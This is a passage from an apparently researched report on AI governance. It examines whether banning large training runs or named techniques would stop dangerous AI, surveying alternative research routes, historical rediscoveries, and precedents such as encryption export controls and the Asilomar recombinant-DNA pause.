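The finished model has 15 million weights and takes a few hours to train on a single graphics processor. Five hours on a processor as fast as an H100 would allow at most about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly half of Barnett's count for the experiments behind the transformer. The model planned up to 48 times faster than one built on a large pre-trained encoder, and its success rate at pushing a block into position was 18% higher than that of the most similar earlier method. These results are real but modest. The tests were pushing a block,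 moving a cube, crossing between two rooms and bending an arm with two joints.

Larger models have done somewhat harder tasks. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings, after which it could move unfamiliar objects with a robot arm. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey, reports that the robot version of V-JEPA 2 needs about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with about four minutes for a similar model that generates pixels. A 16-second delay before each action is still too long for many practical tasks.

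It is unclear how much the extra scale helped. *UniJEPA* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports that V-JEPA 2 succeeded at 71.2% of planning tasks and the tiny LeWorldModel at 68.9%. World models may need little compute, or the tasks may have been too easy to show what a larger model can do. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) calls the results on action planning so far "promising yet still limited". Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's own circle in May found current models brittle.

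Investors are far more confident. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in its first round, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. Its backers include NVIDIA, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, a French report, notes that the company had no product or research result at the time, so the valuation mainly reflected its founders' reputation. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money. In June 2026, Amazon and the investment arms of NVIDIA and AMD joined a €267 million round for another world-model company, Odyssey ML, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026).

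The main unsolved step is planning over long periods. A person who wants to become a doctor plans in years, then in courses, then in evenings of study, rather than in individual muscle movements. IO+ lists this kind of layered planning among the technical challenges for AMI, along with persistent memory and noisy sensor data. LeCun, a founder of AMI, claims that his approach will overcome these problems and overtake language models, but this is still unproven.

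LeCun's route is also less different from theirs than his rhetoric suggests. LeWorldModel replaces the text and changes what the network predicts, but its encoder and predictor are still transformers, trained together by gradient descent.

### Learning from experience

LeWorldModel learned from recordings of actions that other programs had chosen. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the development of the Go program AlphaGo, want machines to collect their own data by acting in the world. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating human text can't take a system much beyond what people already know. They want systems to learn from the measurable results of their actions, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam score.

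Many methods of this kind maintain an estimate *V*(*s*) of how much reward will follow from each situation *s*. When an action leads to a reward *r* and a new situation *s*′, the system updates the old estimate:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α[*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)].

Here α sets the size of the correction, and γ, which is at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose a program rates a chess position at 5, makes a move that brings no immediate reward, and reaches a position it rates at 8. With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the first position's rating rises to 5.3. Over many games, the value of winning spreads backward to the moves that made it possible, without anyone having to label those moves as good.

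In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025), Silver, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a neural network produce the update rule, and adjusted that network according to how well agents learned from the rule. After training on 57 Atari games, the network produced a rule that beat the rules people had designed for the same games. A version trained on more environments also did well in games it had not seen. The search used roughly a thousand cores of Google's AI chips for under three days, or about 10²² operations. That is far less computation than training a leading language model takes, which suggests that researchers can partly automate the search for new techniques at moderate expense.

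All of this happened in games, which a computer can play much faster than real time. A standard Atari test gives the program 200 million frames per game, or about 38 days of continuous play. A clinical trial or a new business can't be run a million times over. Silver has left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, and press reports in 2026 put its first funding round at about $1 billion. He hopes a system can discover knowledge without starting from human data. AlphaZero, another of his programs, did so for chess and Go, where the rules are exact and practice is easy to simulate. Nobody has shown that this works without those conditions.

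A second problem Sutton has worked on is that networks gradually lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), he, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained a network to tell apart one pair of image types after another. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Continually resetting a few of the least-used units largely prevented the decline, but the networks they tested were small.

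Language model developers already use reinforcement learning after pre-training, so the disagreement is over whether a system should start from human text. If Silver is right, a restriction on large text collections would stop his competitors without blocking his own approach.

### Program search and very small networks

François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests, has long argued that intelligence involves working out new rules from a few examples. In the original test, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Program search treats the rule as a short computer program. A computer tries programs until one reproduces all the examples, then runs that program on a new grid. This takes very little data, and the computer can check each program against the examples.

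The difficulty is the number of possible programs. With 100 possible operations and a program ten steps long, there are 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, programs to try. A computer that tested a billion a second would need more than 3,000 years. If a neural network could narrow each step to the five most promising operations, fewer than 10 million programs would remain, and the search would take a hundredth of a second. The approach therefore depends almost entirely on how well the network narrows the choices.

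Bostrom's article for The Conversation describes AIXI, the extreme case in which nothing guides the search. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent that considers every program that could explain its experience. It would be superintelligent given enough computing power, but the amount it needs is physically impossible, so AIXI shows only that neural networks aren't necessary if computing power is unlimited.

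Chollet and Mike Knoop founded the company Ndea in 2025 to combine program search with neural networks that guide the search. Their argument that this will lead to general intelligence is largely a forecast. The best-known results from ARC competition entrants came from a slightly different approach, very small networks that revise their own answers.

One route is the Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal described in *Less is More* (2025). It has two layers and 7 million weights, and keeps a draft answer and a separate set of working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to improve the draft, and then starts again from the improved draft, up to 16 times. Jolicoeur-Martineau reported scores of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2, and ARC Prize measured about 40% and 6% on hidden puzzles. Training took two or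 three days on four H100s, or at most about 10²¹ operations.

Those scores were higher than those of many language models of the time that were thousands of times larger. Large models have since overtaken them by a wide margin, and the Tiny Recursive Model can only solve the type of puzzle it was trained on, so it can't read a sentence.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu, is even more minimal, with 76,000 weights and no pre-training. It trains from scratch on each puzzle for about 20 minutes on a gaming graphics card, using only the examples in that puzzle. It solved 20% of a standard set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. So a system can show a little of this ability without a large dataset or much compute, though CompressARC still uses a neural network and gradient descent.

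ARC Prize's 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 tightly limited computing power. A team from NVIDIA won with 24% by adapting a small language model from Alibaba and training it on a great many artificial puzzles. The contest was meant to encourage new ideas, but the winning entry still depended on a language model. All of these methods have yet to move from puzzles, where a program either reproduces the examples or doesn't, to problems that nobody can state so exactly.

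### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search, which varies many candidates and keeps the best, can produce intelligence, since natural evolution did. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimated that repeating the evolution of nervous systems within a year would require a computer that performs between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. He noted that a deliberate search for intelligence could avoid much of nature's waste, which might reduce the requirement by five, ten or twenty-five orders of magnitude.

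The range is too wide to be useful, as he more or less admitted. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the total is between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. Subtracting 25 orders of magnitude from the low end leaves 3 × 10¹³ operations, which a modern phone could do in a minute, while subtracting five from the high end leaves 3 × 10⁴⁶, which no one will ever be able to pay for.

The most successful evolutionary system of 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, avoided much of the waste by using a language model, Gemini. AlphaEvolve gives Gemini a program and its score, and Gemini suggests a change. A computer tests the new program, and good ones go into a pool from which later suggestions start. This takes fewer attempts because many of Gemini's suggestions are sensible, while most random changes break a program. According to Google's report, thousands of suggestions are enough, where an earlier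 system needed millions. The report doesn't state how much computing power the project used in total.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method mathematicians had used since 1969. It also sped up one calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which shortened that training by 1%. These results have been demonstrated, but they belong at least partly to the language model route, because AlphaEvolve relies on Gemini to suggest the changes. Anything that stopped Google from training Gemini would have stopped AlphaEvolve too. Other companies are working on similar combinations, including Sakana AI in Tokyo, which raised about $135 million in November 2025.

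Evolution without a language model has also advanced. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), Bidipta Sarkar and colleagues pre-trained a small recurrent language model from scratch without backpropagation. They changed the network's weights in random directions, then moved them toward the changes that did best. The changes had a simple structure that a chip can process in large batches, so the team could test hundreds of thousands of variants at once. Few people would have tried this a year earlier, even at this size, but a small model doesn't refute the earlier calculation about random directions, which suggested that such methods become hopelessly inefficient in very large networks.

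Neither version has a way to score general intelligence. AlphaEvolve works on problems where a program can score every candidate, and evolution selects for whatever the test rewards. An evolutionary route to dangerous AI would therefore need a test so broad that only a generally capable system could pass it, such as a rich simulated world. Running that test would probably take most of the computing power.

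### Brain-inspired algorithms

Researchers could copy the brain instead of repeating the evolutionary search that produced it. In his article, Bostrom calls this neuromorphic AI and suggests that programmers may need only a few more of the brain's basic principles, without the biological details. Byrnes has the most definite idea of what is missing. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he describes the cortex as roughly 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of cells, that all run more or less the same learning algorithm from a random start.

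No experiment has come close to reproducing such an algorithm, but there are partial imitations, which leave out very different things. In predictive coding, each layer of a network tries to predict the activity of the next, and each connection changes according to the local error, with no backward pass through the whole network. The method had usually failed beyond a handful of layers until 2025, when Francesco Innocenti and colleagues used it to train networks of up to 128 layers on simple image tasks. Their networks were tiny by commercial standards, and on ordinary chips the method usually takes more computation than backpropagation, because the activity has to settle before the connections can change.

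The Thousand Brains Project, a nonprofit that Jeff Hawkins started, has received funding from the Gates Foundation and developed a system called Monty. Monty moves a simulated sensor over an object and stores the touch or visual data from each location. It learned to recognize 77 household objects this way without gradient descent and, according to its developers, with a tiny fraction of the computation that a transformer needs. Recognizing household objects is much simpler than doing research, and no one knows whether the same mechanism could handle abstract ideas, although Hawkins believes it can.

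SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is by far the largest of these systems, with versions of 7 billion and 76 billion weights. Its units communicate with something like the brief pulses of nerve cells, which can save energy because most units are inactive at any moment. Its developers started from Alibaba's Qwen models and trained them on another 150 billion tokens of text. Because SpikingBrain is a modified language model, it provides good evidence about energy use but isn't evidence of a separate route.

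The main unsolved problem is finding out which features of the brain matter. Someone who copies the pulses but not the learning rule, for example, may miss what matters. Byrnes expects a sharp jump in ability once somebody finds the right algorithm, but both the jump and the algorithm are conjecture.

### Whole brain emulation

Copying a whole brain, known as emulation, might avoid that question. In the process Bostrom's article describes, technicians preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with microscopes. Software traces every nerve cell and connection through the images to build a three-dimensional map. Researchers then add a mathematical model of how each type of cell behaves and run the result on a computer. This would need very advanced technology but, he thinks, no new theory of intelligence.

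In April 2025, the MICrONS consortium published the largest map yet of part of a mammal's brain. It covers a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. The researchers also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the cells while the mouse was alive. A US intelligence research agency and the National Institutes of Health paid for most of the work. The images take up 1.6 petabytes. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimeters, so images of the same quality would fill about 2 billion one-terabyte drives.

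Storage is probably not the hardest part. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 nerve cells, since 1986, but they still can't use it to reproduce the worm's full behavior. The diagram shows which cells connect but little about how strong the connections are, how chemicals spreading through the tissue affect them, or how they change with learning. Work on the fruit fly is more encouraging. Philip Shiu and colleagues used a map of the fly's roughly 140,000 brain cells, published in 2024, to build a very simple model that correctly predicted which cells respond to taste and help start feeding. The model covers only one reflex-like behavior, but it needed little computing power.

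Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that slicing a dead brain will never be enough to emulate it. He says much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and synapses, so researchers will have to observe it at that scale in living tissue, with tiny probes that no one has yet built. This is an argument rather than a result, and the fly model is weak evidence against it. But if he is right, emulation has a bottleneck that no other route shares.

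Research on emulation could help other routes long before emulation succeeds. Eth expects brain-inspired AI to need a conceptual understanding of the brain and emulation to need a detailed one, and the same experiments often provide both. A government that blocked brain scanning to prevent emulation might therefore slow brain-inspired research too. It probably wouldn't stop that research, because nobody has shown that the principles still missing are visible only at the level of detail that scanning provides.

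### Which components the routes share

The table compares the routes on six components. A plain "yes" or "no" describes how the systems above work, or follows from the route's definition. A question mark means the entry is a guess about what a dangerous system would need. Evolution has two rows because AlphaEvolve depends on a language model and Sarkar's method doesn't.

| Route | Neural networks | Gradient descent | Large datasets | Specialized chips | Large training compute | Advanced brain imaging |
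|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| World models | yes | yes | yes? | yes | yes? | no |
| Learning from experience | yes | yes | no? | yes | yes? | no |
| Program search | yes? | yes? | no? | yes? | unknown | no |
| Evolution with a language model | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Evolution from scratch | yes? | no | no? | yes? | yes? | no |
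| Brain-inspired algorithms | yes? | no? | no? | yes? | no? | no? |
| Whole brain emulation | yes | in tools only | yes (scans) | yes? | no? | yes |

An emulation is a neural network copied from a brain instead of trained, so it may need little training compute even if running it takes a great deal. It uses gradient descent only indirectly, in the software that traces cells through the brain images. The "no?" under training compute for brain-inspired algorithms rests mostly on Byrnes's reasoning about the brain. The entry for program search is "unknown" because nobody knows how good a guide the search would need.

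Only neural networks and specialized chips appear in all eight rows. Gradient descent and large training compute each appear in five. Eth compared only three routes and also found that computing hardware was the only requirement they shared. But neither neural networks nor specialized chips would be a good target for a ban. A neural network is mathematics that any programmer can write, and "specialized chips" here includes the gaming card that ran CompressARC. Banning every such card would block the approaches in all eight rows, but it would also make most computer games unplayable.

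Regulators would more likely restrict large training runs. That would block the five routes marked "yes" in that column, including all those with the strongest results so far. Adding a ban on advanced brain imaging would block emulation. Program search and brain-inspired algorithms would remain, and of the bans the table suggests, only one on neural networks or ordinary graphics cards would block them. Whether large compute is a bottleneck for dangerous AI therefore depends on these two routes, which have the most question marks in the table. Their best systems so far can solve colored puzzles and recognize household objects, so there is little reason to expect either route to produce dangerous AI first, and hardly any basis for estimating how far behind each one is.

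Bostrom's argument also looks weaker than the table's eight rows would suggest. Evolution with a language model has the same entries as language models in every column, so it would be almost no use as a backup if they failed. World models and learning from experience don't depend on text, but if networks trained by gradient descent have some deep limitation, both would probably share it. Evolution from scratch, brain-inspired algorithms and emulation are the best candidates for succeeding where the others fail. AMI Labs, Ineffable Intelligence and the language model companies are also spending the least on these three routes.

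## When one technique is blocked, how soon is it rediscovered or replaced?

A ban on one technique can fail even if nobody finds a completely different route. Somebody may rediscover a technique that its inventors kept secret, or builders may switch to a close substitute that the ban doesn't cover. Sociologists have studied rediscovery for about a century, mostly by collecting cases in which several people had the same idea. The evidence on substitutes comes from past laws and treaties, few of them about AI.

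### Lists of simultaneous discoveries

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions, in fields from astronomy to practical machinery, that more than one person had made. According to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place. The Columbia University sociologist Robert Merton called such cases "multiples". In 1961 he reported on 264 that he and Elinor Barber had examined, of which 179 had exactly two discoverers.

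Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas, arguing that all discoveries are in principle multiples, so those made only once need a special explanation (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). For example, the chemist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, and others later made them again. Lemley (2011), writing about patent law, similarly argues that independent teams invented almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time.

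For a ban, the time between independent discoveries matters more than the number of cases, and that time varies widely on the 1922 list. Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley both appear under 1774 for oxygen. Robert Boyle found his gas law 14 years before Edme Mariotte did, and Gregor Mendel worked out some rules of heredity 35 years before three botanists rediscovered them in 1900. The list also includes a principle of hydrostatics found by both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived about 1,800 years apart.

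Some of the later discoverers also had help. Galileo is listed as an inventor of the telescope, but he started building his in 1609 after hearing about a Dutch one. Someone who knows that a device exists and roughly what it does has a much easier job than the first inventor. Kang and Bekkers (2022) ask how much parallel inventors work independently and how much they pick up each other's ideas, and note that researchers had hardly studied this.

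One way around the problem is to look at societies that had no contact with each other. *Progression of the Inevitable*, by the writer Kevin Kelly, points out that technologies appeared in much the same order on different continents in ancient times. But they could appear much later on one continent than on another. People in Mesopotamia were writing more than two thousand years before anyone in Central America.

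In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) himself points out a more basic gap in the evidence. We know who made each discovery but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so we can't use a list of successes to estimate how many researchers it takes to make a discovery likely within a given time.

### How often would an abandoned idea come back?

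Studies that look across a whole field find much less duplication than studies of famous cases. Clancy reviews several in *How common is independent discovery?*. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the chance of being beaten at some point during a project was about 2.5%.

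Structural biology gives a more direct measure, because researchers deposit the shapes of proteins in a confidential database before they publish. A study of the records found that more than one team had independently worked on 2.9% of the proteins. Overlap is even rarer among patents. Until 2013, US law gave a patent to the first person to invent something, so the patent office had to decide between rival claims. It made 1,329 such decisions from 1998 to 2014, about one for every 5,000 patents over a similar period.

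Clancy converts these rates into waiting times. If a researcher drops an idea, and the chance that somebody else finds it is *p* in each later year, then the chance that nobody has found it after *t* years is (1 − *p*)^*t*. The first row below uses the rate for a typical paper, and the second uses 10%, Clancy's illustrative rate for an important one.

| Chance of rediscovery each year | Nobody after 5 years | Nobody after 20 years | Years until an even chance |
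|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 88% | 60% | 27 |
| 10% | 59% | 12% | 6.6 |
| 72% | 0.2% | almost 0% | 0.5 |

The last row is for a very popular problem. In the protein data, the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If 50 teams each had an independent 2.5% chance, the chance of at least one success within a year would be 1 − 0.975⁵⁰, or 72%. Real teams share ideas and obstacles, so they are not fully independent, but the difference between 27 years and six months is far too large for that to matter much.

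Thousands of researchers are trying to improve AI, so a technique they already expect to be valuable belongs near the bottom of the table, while one whose importance nobody expects belongs nearer the top. Clancy thinks ideas whose importance is clear only in retrospect are the easiest to lose, because few people look for them and others may not return to the problem for a long time.

The rates might also change. A missing idea can become easier to find as people learn more about the surrounding subject, but researchers can also move on and forget the question.

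Wars are a rough test of what happens when researchers lose contact. During the First World War, scientific journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The two sides worked on increasingly different topics instead of making the same discoveries in parallel. The Cold War had similar effects in mathematics. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet colleagues had worked extensively on similar ones. However, Clancy finds no clear sign that Western mathematics became much better overall once the barriers fell, perhaps because the most important results had already crossed them or had been found independently on both sides.

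At least two techniques for making or breaking codes were kept secret and later found by other researchers. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a practical way for people to exchange coded messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept this secret until 1997, but three researchers in the United States found essentially the same method in 1977, four years after Cocks. By 1974, researchers at IBM knew of a powerful technique for attacking codes, but kept it secret at the US government's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990, at least 16 years after IBM learned of it.

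So one secret lasted four years and the other about 16, at a time when very few academics worked on codes. Far more people now work on AI, which suggests shorter delays, but two cases are too few to estimate how much shorter.

Merton's point about unsuccessful researchers also suggests that regulators could delay a discovery by reducing the number of groups working on it. He warned that if funders supported only one or a few groups per problem, to avoid duplicated effort, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable" for some time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting research as well as compute. In the example with 50 teams, a cut to five would increase the time needed for an even chance of success from about six months to five and a half years. Merton thought one scientific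 genius could do the work of a considerable number of other scientists, so the cut would achieve less if the best researchers carried on.

### Backpropagation, found several times

Several people invented backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight in a network should change. Control engineers such as Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson used closely related calculations in the early 1960s. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method for computer programs in 1970, without applying it to neural networks. Paul Werbos proposed something similar in his 1974 doctoral thesis and later applied it to neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each described a version in 1985, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made it popular.

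The 1986 paper on backpropagation came 16 years after Linnainmaa's work and one year after Parker's and LeCun's. Neither interval is quite how long a ban would have delayed the method. Few people worked on neural networks in the 1970s, and computers were too slow for impressive demonstrations, so a ban on Werbos's method would have stopped almost nobody from using it. By 1985 interest had revived and several groups wanted a way to train networks with more than one layer, and the method then appeared repeatedly within a short time.

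Merton noticed that a discovery can have no effect because nobody hears about it, and that a field is more likely to notice a discovery that is made repeatedly. Backpropagation fits this pattern well. An idea that seems to have disappeared may therefore still be in a library, where anyone who realizes they need it can look it up.

Modern rediscoveries can be even closer together. In December 2013, Diederik Kingma and Max Welling posted a paper on the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and generate new examples. Less than a month later, Danilo Rezende and two colleagues at DeepMind posted essentially the same idea. Neither team had time to copy the other's paper, but both had read the same earlier work and wanted to solve the same problem, so the case is weak evidence of what a researcher outside that community would have found.

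### Three reasoning models in four months

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering. A little over four months later, on January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot released Kimi k1.5, both also trained with reinforcement learning to reason this way. OpenAI had not published its training recipe, and it hid most of o1's reasoning from users.

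DeepSeek and Moonshot probably worked out most of their methods themselves. DeepSeek published its main reinforcement learning method in February 2024, before o1 came out. Many outsiders guessed that o1 depended on something complicated, such as a second model that scored every step of the reasoning, or a search through many possible next steps. DeepSeek reported trying both without much success. Moonshot also got good results without them, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. The two companies probably wouldn't both have settled on such a simple recipe by copying a complicated one.

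OpenAI's competitors did not decide what to look for independently, though. OpenAI had announced that o1's performance came from reinforcement learning and shown that its scores rose with more training and more time to think. Its competitors therefore knew that the approach worked and was worth a lot of money. They may have had a hint even earlier, since Reuters reported in November 2023 on an OpenAI project that had made progress in mathematical reasoning.

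OpenAI also says it has evidence that DeepSeek used outputs from OpenAI's models for training. DeepSeek denies deliberately training R1 on them, but says its base model learned from web pages, some of which may have contained those outputs. If copying played a part, the four-month gap is even weaker evidence of how quickly a technique can be discovered independently.

The case therefore shows how fast well-equipped companies can reproduce a success they have heard about. If OpenAI had kept o1 completely secret, the others might have taken a year or longer, because they would have had to pick this approach out of many. Once DeepSeek and Moonshot had published their reports, nobody needed to rediscover the method, and a ban would have had to stop people from using something anyone could read about.

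### Ideas that took surprisingly long

Other discoveries came long after they had become possible. In a passage on the blog (Roughly) Daily, the technology writer Brian Potter gives the example of the maser, a microwave forerunner of the laser. Its scientific and technical ingredients were available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them in the 1950s. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes mentions the "torpedo bat", an unusually shaped baseball bat that became famous in 2025, more than a century after professional baseball began. He also thinks researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework.

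Many modern neural networks use a unit that outputs max(0, *x*), passing on positive inputs unchanged and replacing negative ones with zero. Kunihiko Fukushima used this function in 1969, but most researchers preferred smooth curves until about 2010, when several groups found that the simpler function made deep networks much easier to train. Researchers could have tried it decades earlier, although they might not have noticed the benefit on the small networks of the time.

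Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money, because profitable fields attract many inventors. This is why the wheeled suitcase is a more memorable example than an improvement to the car engine.

The maser also shows that more than one group can independently make a discovery even when it comes late. Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov worked out the same principle in the Soviet Union at about the same time as Townes, and the three shared a Nobel Prize. An idea that took a long time to discover can therefore be rediscovered quickly. A recent change in equipment or in the problems people cared about may have made the idea easier for everyone to see.

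The longest delays in these examples came before the first discovery, but lawmakers can only block a particular technique after somebody has described it. By then, the second discovery may be close, or the first may be public. To get the longer delay, a government would have to restrict research before knowing what researchers would find.

### Laws that named AI techniques

Two attempts to name techniques in rules about AI went wrong in opposite ways. In April 2021, the European Commission proposed an AI Act that defined AI as software developed with one or more of the techniques listed in an annex: machine learning, approaches based on logic and stored knowledge, and statistical approaches, including search and optimization. The Commission could add to the list later.

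The list was so broad that switching techniques would hardly have helped anyone escape it. It also risked covering much ordinary software, such as programs that use search and optimization to plan delivery routes. In December 2022 the EU's member states agreed to delete the annex, and the final Act of 2024 defines AI mainly by what a system does, which is to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Act also presumes that a general model poses systemic risks if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP of compute. The list never took effect, so it delayed nobody. Even in force, it would not have prohibited the techniques it named, but only determined which products the other rules covered.

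The United States had done the opposite in January 2020, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of one type of software for analyzing satellite and aerial images. The rule covered software specially designed to train a "deep convolutional neural network", a type of network that scans small patches of an image for patterns. The rule applied only if the software also had four particular features, including a graphical interface in which users mark examples of an object. Exporters needed a license to send it to any country except Canada.

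A substitute for the network named in the rule appeared within ten months. In October 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google published *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, which showed that a transformer trained on enough data could classify images about as well as the best convolutional networks. The transformer cuts each image into small squares and treats them like words. A developer could in principle use such a network for satellite images without meeting the rule's description, just as language model developers can replace the transformer's standard attention.

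There is no public evidence that the rule delayed anyone. It did not cover freely published software, and it was meant as a narrow, temporary control on one type of product, not on image recognition in general. Still, it is the closest precedent for a ban on a named AI technique, and researchers who were not trying to evade it made its key term outdated in less than a year.

Singling out one technique can also increase support for its rivals. *Foom & Doom 1* complains that campaigns against dangerous AI focus on language models, which lets researchers who want to replace language models present their own work as the safe alternative. A ban that named language models could make that claim even more persuasive to investors.

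### Export controls on encryption

Before 1996, the United States treated most encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. From 1992, companies could get quick approval to export ordinary consumer software if it used one of two named ciphers with a key of at most 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰, or about 10¹², possible values. In August 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez found the key to a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, mostly using about 120 workstations. A 128-bit key, which Netscape could use in the browser it sold in the United States, would have taken the same computers roughly 10²⁶ times as long to find.

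Anyone abroad who really wanted strong encryption could get it. Phil Zimmermann's program Pretty Good Privacy spread around the world soon after its release in 1991, and later versions used a cipher designed in Switzerland. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. President Clinton moved commercial encryption out of the weapons category in November 1996, and the government dropped most of the remaining export limits in 2000.

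So the controls barely delayed determined users, but they delayed ordinary users by several years, because most people used whatever encryption came with their browser. As with AI, the methods were public, and anyone could copy the finished software almost for free. But a single programmer could write a strong encryption program on a home computer, and nobody can yet train a leading AI model on one. If an AI technique becomes cheap enough to use at home, a ban on it would probably work about as well as the encryption controls did. As long as training takes a large data center, regulators have a physical site to inspect, which they never had with encryption.

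### Iraq's obsolete route to enriched uranium

Iraq's nuclear program was, at least in principle, easier to see than software. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up any nuclear weapons program, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent inspectors. That summer they uncovered a large secret project to enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation. The United States had used this method during the Second World War but abandoned it because other methods were much more efficient.

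Export controls and foreign intelligence agencies had concentrated on newer methods, partly because hardly anyone expected a country to choose such a wasteful one. The older method suited Iraq because local industry could make more of the equipment and much of the American research on it was public. In 1992 the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to control a much longer list of equipment that also has ordinary industrial uses.

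Iraq had been working on enrichment since the early 1980s and still didn't have enough material for a bomb when the war began. It is hard to say how much of that delay came from export controls, because Iraq was also trying to build centrifuges, a more modern method, and had many technical problems that the controls hadn't caused. But the case shows that a government with enough money may accept a very inefficient substitute, and that inspectors can miss it if they look only for the best method.

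The AI equivalent would be a state that could not use transformers and instead trained an old recurrent network with hundreds of times as much compute. That would take an enormous number of chips, so inspectors counting chips would be more likely to notice it than inspectors looking for transformers.

### Why some restraint held

In the best-known success, biologists restricted their own work. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that bacteria with new genes might spread disease. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments, but still advised against the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health made similar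 rules a condition of its funding in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

Most of the affected research waited only about seven months, though some waited until the official rules came out. As far as anyone knows, scientists respected the pause. Few laboratories could do the experiments, nearly all of them depended on public money, and there was no product to sell yet. The rules also came with a substitute that researchers wanted, weakened bacteria that were very unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. Biologists who used them could continue most of their work, so the restriction pushed people toward the safer technique.

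AI may have had a similar chance when a few university groups did most of the research. Today companies have products to protect, many more people know the methods, and nobody has a weakened version of a powerful model that offers the same benefits without the danger.

A treaty ban on blinding laser weapons has lasted much longer. Governments adopted it in October 1995, and it took effect in 1998. It prohibits any laser weapon specifically designed to blind people permanently, so switching to a different type of laser would not get around it. Armies can still use lasers to measure distances or guide missiles. No army is known to have used blinding lasers on a large scale, and the United States had already canceled some of its own projects in 1995.

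But armies gave up very little. They have many other ways to disable an enemy, and the idea of deliberately blinding soldiers disgusted the public. A company or government that gave up the best way of building AI would lose far more. The wording is still a useful model. A rule against systems that can carry out certain kinds of attack, for example, would not become outdated when the technique changed. But such a rule would be difficult to check, because an inspector can usually tell what a laser weapon is for by examining it, but may not find out what an AI system can do until after someone has trained it.

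## Could a new paradigm bring a sudden take-off?

If inspectors can't tell what an AI system can do until someone has trained it, a government needs some time between the first worrying system and a catastrophic one. How much time it gets depends on the speed of the take-off, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Language models have improved in publicly visible steps. A different paradigm might give far less warning, and researchers have disagreed since at least 2008 about how likely that is.

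### One key insight or many small ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expected a single AI project to pull far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected many projects to improve together over a much longer period, as firms did in the Industrial Revolution. They debated this on a shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011.

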